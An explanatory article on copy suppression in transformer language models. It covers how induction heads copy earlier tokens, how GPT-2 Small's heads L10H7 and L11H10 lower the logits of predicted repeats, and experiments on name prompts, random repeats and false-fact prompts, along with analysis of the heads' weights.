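# Copy suppression and anti-repetition mechanisms in transformer language models

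## How transformers copy earlier words, and what copy suppression means

Copy suppression is a mechanism in transformer language models that lowers the probability of a word when the model is about to repeat it from earlier in the text. A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a stretch of text; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such networks. Because ordinary text often repeats itself, training produces components that copy earlier words, but it also produces components that reduce copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and studied the mechanism in one component of GPT-2 Small, the smallest of a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019.

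### From text to probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, each of them a word or part of a word, often together with the space in front of it. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At every position in the text the model produces one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

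pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. Lowering one token's logit therefore raises the probability of every other token, even if the other logits stay the same.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p over a very large number of predictions, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a single prediction, −log p is close to zero if the model confidently predicted the correct token and large if it confidently predicted a wrong one.

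A toy example shows how suppression can lower or raise the loss. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and, after "All's fair in love and", gives " love" a logit of 3, " war" a logit of 2 and " peace" a logit of 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%, so the loss is 1.35 if " war" comes next. Subtracting 2 from the logit of " love" raises the probability of " war" to 67% and cuts that loss to 0.41. If " love" comes next instead, the same subtraction raises the loss from 0.35 to 1.41. The subtraction therefore lowers the average loss here only if " love" is wrong more than about 53% of the time, while the original prediction implied that it would be wrong less than 30% of the time.

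### The residual stream and the two halves of an attention head

The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2), and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and treats it as the channel through which the layers communicate. After the last layer, the network multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix, which holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. A vector that points along the " love" direction raises the logit of " love", and one that points the opposite way lowers it.

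The residual stream is a sum, so a later component can cancel an earlier one's output by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this routinely, and suggested that these components free up room in the stream by deleting information from other layers.

Each transformer layer has a set of attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately. Only attention heads connect a word to its earlier occurrences, so any sensitivity to repetition depends on them. GPT-2 Small has twelve layers of twelve heads each. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10.

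Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i. An attention head works in three steps:

1. It multiplies xᵢ by one matrix to get a query, W_Q xᵢ, and multiplies the stream at each position j, up to and including i, by another to get a key, W_K xⱼ. The dot product of query and key, after a fixed rescaling, is the attention score.
2. It applies softmax to the scores, which gives a set of weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to one. These weights are the head's attention.
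3. It adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ to the stream at position i. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what information the head takes from each position and in what form it arrives.

The matrices W_Q and W_K make up the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. W_V and W_O make up the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends there. The two circuits are separate enough to study one at a time. Elhage and colleagues describe running a model once to record every attention weight, then running it again with those weights frozen. In their simplified attention-only models, this makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens. The separation also allows two heads to attend to the same word and have opposite effects on it.

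Multiplying a head's OV circuit by the embedding matrix (which turns tokens into vectors) on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other produces a table of the head's effects on next-token logits. Each column stands for a token the head might attend to, and each row for a possible next token. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries. The diagonal entries show how attending to a token affects that same token's logit. Mostly positive diagonal entries indicate a head that copies, and mostly negative ones a head that suppresses. In a model with a single attention layer, Elhage and colleagues judged 10 of the 12 heads to be copying significantly. They used a related summary based on the table's eigenvalues, and conceded that no single statistic captures every sense of copying.

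### Why copying pays, and how an induction head does it

So much copying makes sense because a word that has appeared once in a document often appears again. *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* (Church, 2000) uses the name Noriega as an example. If a document mentions Noriega with probability p, and mentions were independent, two mentions would have probability p². Church found a figure closer to p/2, which means that once the name has appeared, the chance that it appears again is near one half. For a name that appears in one document in a thousand, independence predicts two mentions in one document in a million, while the estimate from real text is about one in two thousand.

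Linguists call this burstiness. *Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015) attributes it to differences between texts. The first occurrence of a word is evidence about what kind of text it is in, and so about how often the word will recur. The study also found that the effect is stronger for rarer words. A model that raised the logit of every rare word already in the text would therefore predict better than one that ignored the earlier text. The copying heads in one-layer models do roughly this, attending to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raising their logits, regardless of how the text used those tokens.

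An induction head is more precise. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Suppose the text contains a token A followed by a token B, and some way further on A appears again. In the simplest version the mechanism runs as follows:

1. At the position of B, a head in an earlier layer attends one position back and adds information about A to B's residual stream. Researchers call it a previous-token head.
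2. At the second A, the induction head forms a query from A. The key at B's position now carries the information that A came just before, so query and key match, and the head attends to B.
3. The head's OV circuit has a positive diagonal, so attending to B raises the logit of B.

This copying takes two layers because B and the second A share no information until the earlier head supplies it, as Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. GPT-2 may also copy in another way. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) saw evidence that an earlier head carries the position of the first A to the second A, and that the induction head then shifts that position forward by one.

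The usual test for an induction head is a string of random tokens followed by the same string again. Because the tokens are random, knowing which words usually go together doesn't help, so a head that attends to the right place and raises the right token must be using the repetition. Adam Scherlis of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, whose replication Olsson and colleagues published alongside their own results, checked how well the simple description fits in two-layer models. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with a fixed rule of attending exactly one token back kept 99% of the head's reduction in loss. A similarly simple rule for the induction head kept about 65%, and letting the rule match on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The simple description is broadly right, but real induction heads also do things it leaves out.

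Copying can also make predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues compared one of their models before and after its induction heads formed, using the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The later model was much better at predicting the last part of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs in the passage. It was worse at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs". One passage is only an illustration, but this is exactly the error the mechanism would produce, since it strongly favours a word that fitted last time even when it no longer fits.

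### Copy suppression, negative heads and anti-induction heads

McDougall and colleagues define copy suppression by three steps:

1. Prior copying. Components in earlier layers predict that the next token will be one that already stands in the text.
2. Attention. A later head detects that prediction and attends back to the earlier instance of the token.
3. Suppression. The head writes to the residual stream against that token, which lowers its logit.

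One of their examples is the phrase "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords". After the second "Adobe", the earlier layers predict "Adobe" again. The suppressing head attends to a previous "Adobe" and pushes that prediction down, which leaves more probability for "passwords". They studied this most closely in head L10H7.

Suppression requires an OV circuit with a negative diagonal and an unusual QK circuit. An induction head's query reflects the current token, whereas a copy-suppression head's query reflects the token the model is currently predicting, and the head attends to earlier occurrences of that token. The head therefore lowers a word's logit only if the word is already in the text and earlier layers strongly predict it. McDougall and colleagues say they cannot explain precisely when the mechanism activates, or how strongly, in different contexts.

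Copy suppression is distinct from two related terms. A negative head is any attention head whose main effect is to reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens. The term does not specify how the head does this. McDougall and colleagues call the definition qualitative and note that such heads tend to be rare, because most heads copy positively. An anti-induction head attends as an induction head does on a pattern A B ... A, but lowers the logit of B instead of raising it. This term describes behaviour on only one kind of input. Olsson and colleagues found such heads in their larger models while looking for induction heads, but did not explain them.

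Copy suppression could explain anti-induction heads. When a sequence containing A followed by B repeats and reaches A again, induction heads in earlier layers predict B. A copy-suppression head in a later layer then attends to the earlier B, because B is both predicted and present in the text, and makes the model less likely to output it. Anyone who tested that head only on repeated sequences would call it an anti-induction head, even though it has no mechanism for matching the second A to the first. Only experiments can show whether the heads that researchers have labelled in these different ways are the same heads.

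### How researchers measure it

The logit lens is the standard way to read the earlier layers' predictions mentioned in step one of the definition. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the network, skipping the remaining layers. On a text containing "when people say plasma" twice, the lens showed GPT-2 arriving at the second "plasma" only in its very last layers. nostalgebraist warned that the lens reveals only some of the information in the stream.

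Direct logit attribution applies the same matrix to the output of a single component. This gives the amount the component adds to or subtracts from a token's logit, excluding its effects through later components.

Ablation means removing a component's output and measuring what changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs, which is closer to what later layers normally receive. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which follows models through training, finds suppressing heads by mean-ablating one head at a time and picking the one whose ablation most weakens the model's preference for the correct name over a repeated one.

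Activation patching takes an internal value from the network's run on one prompt and inserts it into a run on another. If the prediction changes, that value carried information the prediction depends on.

### Penalties that software adds from outside

Many programs that generate text with a language model have a setting called a repetition penalty. After the model computes its logits, the program lowers the logit of each token already in the text, by a fixed amount or a fixed factor, before selecting the next token. Some versions lower a token's logit further each time it occurs. The user chooses the penalty's strength and can turn it off.

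Copy suppression sounds similar to a repetition penalty, but it works differently. The network learns it in training, stores it in its weights, and applies it while still computing its prediction. A basic repetition penalty applies to every token already in the text, including common words like "the", whether or not the model was about to repeat it, whereas a copy-suppression head acts on tokens that earlier layers are predicting. Turning the penalty off leaves copy suppression in place, and experiments on the network's own logits measure copy suppression without the penalty's influence. Generated text is harder to interpret, since a model may avoid repeating itself because of its weights, the software's settings, or both.

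### Habituation or calibration

Copy-suppression heads, which push down repeated words, can be compared to habituation in animals. In habituation, the response to a repeated stimulus progressively falls, then recovers once the stimulus stops. On this reading, the heads reduce the model's response to words the text has already repeated.

A model is well calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often its predictions come true. For example, about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% probability should be right. On this reading, the heads correct overconfident copying, as the subtraction from " love" did in the toy case. McDougall and colleagues favour this account of L10H7.

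Copy suppression could be both habituation and calibration, since habituation concerns how a response changes as repeats accumulate and calibration concerns whether the resulting probabilities are accurate. If training leads a head to correct overconfident copying, that head might also suppress a word more strongly with each further repeat and less strongly once the repeats stop.

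## Tests on designed prompts: names, random repeats and false facts

Researchers first came across suppressing heads in prompts they had written to study something else. With a designed prompt, the researcher knows the right answer in advance and can change one detail at a time, such as a name, to measure how the prediction changes. Such tests can show that a head causes part of a model's answer on a particular task, but not how it behaves across ordinary text, where the same situation may be rare or may turn out differently.

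### The names task

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 Small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, or recipient. John is the subject, and his name appears twice. They called this task indirect object identification and built their prompts from 15 templates, with the two names in either order. They filled the templates with common first names, places and objects, each one token long.

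Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two logits was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. The right name's average probability was only 49%, since many other words can follow "to". Scores on this task depend heavily on the prompts and on what counts as success. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, whereas the 99.3% figure is based only on which of the two names had the higher logit.

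To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues introduced a form of activation patching called path patching, which isolates a head's influence along a chosen route through the network. For the route from one head to the logits, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated random names, and record what every head writes in each run.
2. Run the original sentence again. Replace the chosen head's output with its output from the random-name copy, and hold every other head at its original output.
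3. Measure how far the gap between the two names' logits has moved.

Because the other heads' outputs cannot change in response, the change in the gap reflects what the chosen head contributes directly. If the gap shrinks, the head was pushing the prediction toward the right name, and if it grows, the head was pushing the prediction away from it.

Working backwards from the logits, they found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Its main path starts at the second "John", where some heads detect that the name has occurred before. At the end of the sentence, four heads in layers 7 and 8 copy this information into the queries of three later heads, the name movers. As a result, the name movers attend mostly to "Mary", and they raise the logit of whatever name they attend to.

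The four heads in the middle, which Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads, are an anti-repetition mechanism in their own right, but they do not perform copy suppression. They stop the name movers from copying the repeated name by steering attention away from it. Wang and colleagues patched in altered versions of their output and found that it carries two signals, one for where the first "John" stands and one for which name it is. A simple sum predicts the gap between the names well:

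gap ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal counts as +1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and the name signal counts as 0 when it refers to a random name. On this scale, the position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal. Reversing both signals made the model prefer "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

This mechanism is sensitive to repetition of either name. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that both names occurred twice, GPT-2 Small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a mention of John there instead lowered the error rate slightly, to 0.4%. The researchers did not work out exactly how the circuit handles the extra sentence.

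### The heads that lower the right name

Patching two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, widened the gap. Like the name movers, they attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary", but they lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name mover heads.

One test checked whether the effect held beyond a few sentences by simulating each head attending fully to a single name and computing the logits its OV circuit would produce. For the ordinary name movers, the attended name was among the five most strongly promoted tokens more than 95% of the time. When the sign of the output was reversed for the two negative heads, the attended name was among the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head, so these two heads suppress names in general.

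L10H7 and L11H10 substantially weaken the model's preference for the right name without reversing it. When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit and then removed these two as well, the average logit gap between the right and wrong names was 4.07. Restoring L10H7 alone reduced the gap to 3.13, and restoring L11H10 alone reduced it to 3.27. Either head therefore lowers the odds in favor of the right name from about 59 to 1 to roughly 25 to 1.

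The heads consistently lower the right answer's score. Wang and colleagues speculated that this helps the model "hedge", since a less confident prediction has a lower loss when it is wrong. They did not test this, and the names task is poorly suited to testing it because the model almost never scores the wrong name above the right one.

L10H7 lowers "Mary" because the name movers are about to copy that name. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 mistakenly describes the head as a "subject suppressor", which would mean that it lowers "John". The difference matters for any comparison with habituation, because "John" has already occurred twice and "Mary" only once. On this task, suppression depends on what the model is about to predict rather than on how often a name has been mentioned.

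### Random repeats

Olsson and colleagues had come across similar heads earlier in 2022, when they scored attention heads on repeated strings of random tokens, which have no names or grammar. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that falls on the token an induction head would attend to. Its copying score reflects whether the head raises the logits of the tokens it attends to.

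Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored well on prefix matching but had negative copying scores, and called them "anti-copying prefix-search" heads. They found these heads in their models with more than 16 layers, one with 24 layers and 2.7 billion parameters and the other with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

Even GPT-2 Small, which has only 12 layers, shows this behaviour. When Wang and colleagues ran it on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again, the two negative name movers also lowered the logit of the correct next token. The researchers took this as a sign that the heads do something broader than handling names, but did not investigate further.

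McDougall and colleagues studied this overlap systematically by comparing heads from GPT-style models, Pythia (a family of openly available models from the research group EleutherAI) and models that use the SoLU activation function. They measured each head's direct effect on the logit of the correct token, which was the indirect object in the names task and the token due to repeat in the repeated random strings. They then reversed the sign so that a higher score meant more suppression.

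The two scores correlated strongly among heads with positive scores on both tasks. These heads came from several kinds of model, including a Pythia model with more than six billion parameters. L10H7 in GPT-2 Small had the highest score of any head on both tasks. McDougall and colleagues concluded that suppressing the indirect object and suppressing a random repeat are both "consequences of the same core algorithm", copy suppression.

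The correlation covers only heads that suppress on both tasks, so it does not show that every suppressing head is a general copy suppressor. It also cannot show which algorithm produces the scores.

However, the wording of the prompts helps rule out the possibility that L10H7 is simply an induction head with its sign reversed. In the sentence about Mary and John, the last token is "to", and the earlier "to" came just before "the". A reversed induction head would therefore attend to "the" and lower its logit, leaving "Mary" alone. L10H7 instead lowers the logit of "Mary" in the sentence and of the repeating token in the random string, as expected of a head that acts on whatever the model is about to copy. McDougall and colleagues then tested this account in the head's weights.

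Both tasks are also biased against suppressing heads, because the word the model is about to copy is always the right answer. A head that opposes copying therefore always appears to make the model worse. Neither task includes a prompt like "All's fair in love and", where the copied word is wrong and suppressing it helps. Someone who studied only these tasks could reasonably have concluded that the head was a defect. McDougall and colleagues drew the related lesson that a head studied on one narrow set of prompts can seem to use the details of that task when it is running a much more general procedure.

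### Two meanings of "anti-induction"

McDougall and colleagues renamed Olsson's heads "anti-induction" heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses the term differently, for attention from a later token to the earlier copy of the same token.

When the string "blue seven cat" is repeated, an anti-induction head in McDougall's sense attends from the second "blue" to the first "seven" and lowers the logit of "seven". In the other sense, the head attends from the second "blue" to the first "blue", and its score measures only how much attention it places there. A head can score highly whether it raises, lowers or does not change the logit of "blue", so the term in this second sense does not imply suppression.

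Heads of the second kind closely resemble Wang and colleagues' duplicate token heads, two of which (L0H1 and L3H0) help GPT-2 Small detect the repeated name and so identify the correct one. Two papers that report anti-induction heads may therefore be describing components with unrelated functions, so a reader has to check whether the score includes the effect on the logits.

### Prompts that contradict a known fact

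In another group of experiments, the copied word is false, which reverses the bias of the names task. The researcher states something untrue, and the model can then either repeat it or answer from what it learned in training. The original purpose was to find out how models choose between memory and context.

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tested models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families with false statements about capital cities. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for Poland's capital. Pairing each of 248 countries with the capitals of all the others gave more than 60,000 prompts. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, especially for countries that appear frequently in the training text.

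They then looked for heads that favoured one answer or the other. In Pythia-1.4B, L15H7 was the most effective head for controlling whether the model used the memorised capital. Multiplying the head's value vectors by −0.7, which reverses and slightly weakens its effect, made the model give the city from the prompt 88% of the time and the memorised one 4%. Pushing the model towards the memorised answer was much harder.

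It is unclear whether L15H7 is a copy suppressor, because Yu and colleagues scored each head by the difference between its effects on the two cities' logits. A head that adds 2 to the logit of "Warsaw" gets the same score as one that subtracts 2 from the logit of "London", though only the second opposes copying. Their examination of L15H7's weights suggested that it promotes geographical words, which fits a head that recalls facts at least as well as one that suppresses copying.

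Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, separated the two possibilities. They used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The statements came from CounterFact, a collection of facts paired with false alternatives, and they kept only those for which the model gave the true answer without the false statement in the prompt. They assembled 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 Small and repeated the work on Pythia-6.9B.

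When the prompt included one false sentence, GPT-2 gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one it had learned in 96% of cases. Ortu and colleagues examined the logits layer by layer and found that the false answer began to score higher than the true one after the fifth layer. Attention contributed more to this difference than the multilayer perceptrons did.

All of the most active heads, whichever answer they favoured, attended to the false answer in the first sentence ("Google" in the example). Those that favoured the true answer did so indirectly, by lowering the logit of "Google" while doing little to raise that of "Apple". In GPT-2 the strongest of these were L10H7 and L11H10, the two heads that lower the logit of "Mary" in the names task. These heads also oppose the right answer on prompts where copying is correct, so they appear to favour the truth only on prompts where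 copying is wrong.

### Do these heads respond to falsehood or to copying?

Ortu's result could mean that the heads selectively suppress answers that conflict with what the model learned in training, or that they suppress any answer the model is about to copy, true or false. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to determine which explanation is right, using the same two models and Ortu's prompts. They focused on heads L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2, and L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8 in Pythia-6.9B.

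Their main intervention, taken from Ortu and colleagues, multiplies one attention weight in each chosen head by a factor α. This is the weight from the end of the prompt to the answer stated in the first sentence. Setting α to 0 removes the answer position's contribution to the head's output there, 1 leaves the model unchanged, and 10 multiplies that contribution by ten. They make the change after softmax, so attention to every other position stays the same.

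The table shows how often GPT-2 then gave the true answer, as a percentage of 10,000 prompts with a false first sentence. In the second row, the false statement has a different structure from the sentence GPT-2 has to complete, as in "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google."

| Structure of the two sentences | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.7 | 4.1 | 13.8 | 50.3 | 52.7 | 0.7 |
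| Different | 5.1 | 21.9 | 49.0 | 76.5 | 54.3 | 0.1 |

At their natural strength, the two heads have only a small effect. Removing their response to the false answer lowers GPT-2's share of true answers from 4.1% to 0.7%. The model gives the true answer about half the time only when the heads are made five or ten times stronger, and at 100 times it mostly gives neither answer. When Campregher and colleagues repeated the intervention on randomly chosen heads in the same layers, the model mostly kept repeating the false statement for values of α up to 10, so the improvement comes from these two heads in particular.

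Campregher and colleagues also replaced "Redefine" with each of nine other openings, such as "Repeat" or "Pretend the following is true". None of them changed which answer the important GPT-2 heads favoured. They also tested every pairing of three sentence structures. The best result ranged from 33% to 53% when the two sentences shared a structure, and from 56% to 77% when they did not. They suggest that matching structures produce stronger copying, which takes stronger suppression to overcome. Consistent with this, the best of the tested values of α was 10 for matching structures and 5 for different ones.

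One experiment tested whether the heads selectively suppress falsehoods by replacing the false answer in the prompt with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If they did, strengthening them should have made little difference, but the rate of true answers fell steadily as α rose. GPT-2's rate fell below 90% at α = 5 and below 70% at α = 10. Pythia-6.9B's also fell below 70% at α = 10, and when the model missed the answer it mostly produced "the" or "also". The heads were suppressing the correct answer because it appeared in the prompt and the model was about to repeat it.

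This is good evidence against a purely selective mechanism. If a head ignored true statements, it would have almost no attention on them to multiply, so strengthening it would have changed very little. The heads might still attend somewhat more to false statements than to true ones without intervention. The fall in accuracy at α = 10 would not reveal this, because the researcher sets α. But general copy suppression explains the results without any such preference, and we would also expect it from the names task and the random repeats.

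Campregher and colleagues found further support when they looked at where the true answers came from. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject of the sentence contained the answer, as "Toyota Corolla" does for a question about the car's maker. With α set to 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer for 71% of these prompts and 23% of the others. For 45% of the prompts whose subject didn't contain the answer, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one. After the logit of a false answer is lowered, some other part of the model has to supply an answer, and GPT-2 often copied one from elsewhere in the prompt.

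Pythia-6.9B depended less on such hints. On prompts without one, the intervention raised its share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%. Campregher and colleagues attribute the higher figures to better factual recall in the larger model. Strengthening these heads therefore makes a model more truthful only when the context is wrong and the model can supply the right answer by other means, and it does harm when the context is right.

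### How general the suppression is

A head that doesn't distinguish true answers from false ones can still act mainly on certain kinds of word. Campregher and colleagues grouped their prompts by subject and found that heads contributed more or less strongly depending on whether the answer was, for example, a place, a language or an organisation. In GPT-2, the most influential heads pushed in the same direction in every category and varied only in strength.

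The heads in Pythia-6.9B were more specialised. L20H18, the head that most strongly favoured the true answer, had a large effect on answers about places and languages but almost none in some other categories. Two heads, L18H10 and L24H5, favoured the false answer in some categories and the true one in others. Their average effects across all prompts were close to zero, so anyone looking only at averages would have dismissed them. Campregher and colleagues suspect that heads become more specialised as models grow, but they compared only two models, which also come from different families.

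Another result complicates that suggestion. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced Ortu's main findings on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, then repeated the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They found that Llama's attention heads were much less specialised, with a weaker division between heads that favour the fact and heads that favour the context. Llama 3.1 8B is only slightly larger than Pythia-6.9B, so size alone is unlikely to account for the difference.

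## Reading the weights: how one head in GPT-2 Small suppresses copying

In designed prompts, L10H7 lowers the logit of a word the model is about to copy, but each set of prompts covers only one kind of sentence. The head's weights are the same for every text, so a pattern in them can support a more general claim. McDougall and colleagues worked out from the weights what L10H7 should do, then tested this on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of the web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2. To their knowledge, the result was the most complete description of any component of a large language model, although it leaves part of the head's behaviour unexplained.

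### One prediction, worked through

The phrase "All's fair in love and" shows how the parts of the mechanism work together. The numbers below are invented, and the example includes only two possible next tokens, " love" and " war".

1. The layers before L10H7 give " love" a logit of 5 and " war" a logit of 4. The probability of " love" is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁴), or 0.73.
2. At the position of "and", the residual stream now points partly along the " love" direction. L10H7 turns this into a query that matches the key at the earlier " love", and it places 0.6 of its attention there. The other 0.4 goes to positions that affect neither logit.
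3. For each unit of attention on " love", the head's OV circuit writes −3 to the logit of " love". The head therefore adds 0.6 × (−3) = −1.8.
4. The logit of " love" falls to 3.2, while " war" stays at 4. The probability of " love" is now e³·² / (e³·² + e⁴), or 0.31, and " war" has become the likelier word.

The effect depends on both circuits. If the head had placed only 0.1 of its attention on " love", it would have subtracted 0.3 from the logit and left the probability at 0.67. If the OV circuit had written +3 instead of −3, the same attention would have made " love" more likely. Showing that L10H7 works this way therefore takes separate evidence about what it writes and where it attends, and a test of how much of its behaviour the two together explain.

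### What the head does on ordinary text

McDougall and colleagues began with the predictions that L10H7 improves most. They mean-ablated the head across OpenWebText and sampled from the 5% of predictions where it had the greatest effect, which account for half of its total reduction in loss. They counted a prediction as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- According to the logit lens, one of the ten tokens the model was predicting most strongly just before L10H7 already stood in the text.
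- That token was one of the two that L10H7 attended to most.
- That token was among the ten whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

Eighty percent of the sampled predictions met all three. In one, the text reads "successfully stopped cocaine and", and the earlier layers predict " cocaine" again, but the actual next word is " alcohol". In another, a passage that has mentioned a tourist area in Beijing continues with "A university in", and the next word is " Northeastern" rather than " Beijing".

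This sample contains only predictions that the head improved, so the 80% figure doesn't measure what the head does in the rest of the text, including where it makes predictions worse. But the mechanism in the toy example is common where the head is most useful.

Ablating L10H7's direct path to the logits raised the model's average loss by 0.0102, from about 3.03. Ablating its indirect paths, which run through later components, raised the loss by only 0.0016. Explaining what the head writes directly to the logits can therefore explain most of its contribution to reducing the loss.

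### What the head writes

To isolate the OV circuit, McDougall and colleagues considered an idealised case in which the head puts all its attention on one position, and that position contains information about a single token. The head's effect on every logit is then one column of the matrix

W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)

The matrix is easiest to read from right to left. W_E turns the attended token into a vector, and MLP₀, the multilayer perceptron in the model's first layer, transforms that vector. The head's OV circuit, W_OV, which is the product of W_O and W_V, then acts on the output. The unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the result into logits.

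This is the table of a head's effects described earlier, with the first perceptron added. The addition matters because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, and information about a token's identity seems to reach later layers mainly through the perceptron's output. When McDougall and colleagues deleted the original embedding from the residual stream just after that perceptron, the average loss over 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. They call the perceptron's output the token's effective embedding.

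If L10H7 suppresses whatever it attends to, the diagonal entries of the matrix should be among the most negative in their columns. For 84.70% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten that the head suppressed most when attending to it. By chance, this would happen for about 0.02% of tokens. For 98.86% of tokens, the diagonal entry was in the lowest 5% of its column.

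In real text, each position also carries information about the words around it. McDougall and colleagues took pairs of positions in OpenWebText where L10H7 placed more than 10% of its attention on the earlier one, and computed the direct effect of the information the head moved. The attended token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of these pairs. The small drop from 84.70% suggests that the idealised matrix is a good guide to what the head writes in practice.

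### Related word forms, and words that escape

In 42% of pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of these cases, the token that the head suppressed most was another form of the same word. McDougall and colleagues counted two tokens as forms of the same word if they differed in capitalisation, a leading space or being singular or plural, if they shared a root, as "drive" and "driver" do, or if they differed only because of how GPT-2 splits words.

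In a passage that mentions "America's private prisons" and later "the biggest private", the head attends to " prisons" and suppresses " prison". In a recipe that begins "Wrap up the salmon fillets", it attends to " Wrap" and suppresses " wrapping" just before the word " sealing". The rule about splitting covers words like "Berkeley", which GPT-2 splits into "Ber" and "keley" when it has no leading space but represents as a single token when it does. The head can attend to "keley" and suppress " Berkeley".

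Related tokens tend to have similar vectors, so suppressing one also lowers the others somewhat. McDougall and colleagues thought this was only part of the explanation, because the average cosine similarity between the attended token and the most suppressed one was 0.52, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. They called the broader behaviour "semantic copy suppression". The name is a little misleading, since their rules are mostly about forms of a word, so a head that attended to "car" and suppressed "vehicle" wouldn't count.

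The tokens that L10H7 suppresses least are mostly function words such as " of", " that", " their", " for" and " the". By a looser standard than the ten-token test, the head does not suppress 3,724 tokens, about 7% of the vocabulary. A random sample of these contained few nouns and included "utterly", "obtaining" and "Before".

There are at least two plausible reasons why the head spares many function words, which a basic repetition penalty would penalize most often. One occurrence of " the" gives almost no information about whether it will appear again, so earlier layers probably do little to copy it, which leaves little for a later head to correct. Function words also tend to have shorter unembedding vectors than other tokens in GPT-2 Small, which may make the model's predictions of them less confident to begin with.

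### Where the head attends

The QK circuit has its own matrix:

W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E)

W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices and gives an attention score for each pair of tokens. In the resulting table of scores, each row is a token the model might be predicting (the query), represented by its unembedding vector, and each column is a token that might appear in the text (the key), represented by its effective embedding. A copy-suppression head should score highest on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same. McDougall and colleagues found that 95.72% of the diagonal entries were the largest in their rows, so in this idealised setting the head almost always attends more to the predicted token than to any of the other 50,256 tokens.

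A simpler explanation to rule out is that L10H7 just matches similar vectors. GPT-2 embeds and unembeds tokens with the same matrix, so the vector for predicting " love" resembles the vector for reading it. A head that matched similar vectors would attend from one " love" to another whatever the model was predicting. Some heads do work this way, including L3H0, one of the duplicate token heads that detect the repeated name in the names task.

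McDougall and colleagues tested this by building the query from the embedding of a token in the text instead of the unembedding vector of a predicted token. A head that matches similar vectors should do at least as well with the embedding. They ranked each diagonal entry within its row, so a rank of 1 means the token's strongest match is itself. The table shows the median rank across the vocabulary and gives a range where the result varied slightly by kind of embedding.

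| Head | Query built from a predicted token | Query built from a token in the text |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | 1 | 64 to 79 |
| L3H0 (duplicate token head) | 1,910 to 1,937 | 2 |

L3H0 finds earlier copies of the current token but does badly at finding copies of the predicted token, while L10H7 shows the opposite pattern and is much better with the predicted token. A median rank of 64 to 79 in a vocabulary of about 50,000 still shows some matching of similar vectors, but far too little to explain the first result. The name movers, which also attend to the name the model predicts, had a median rank no better than 561 with any combination of vectors.

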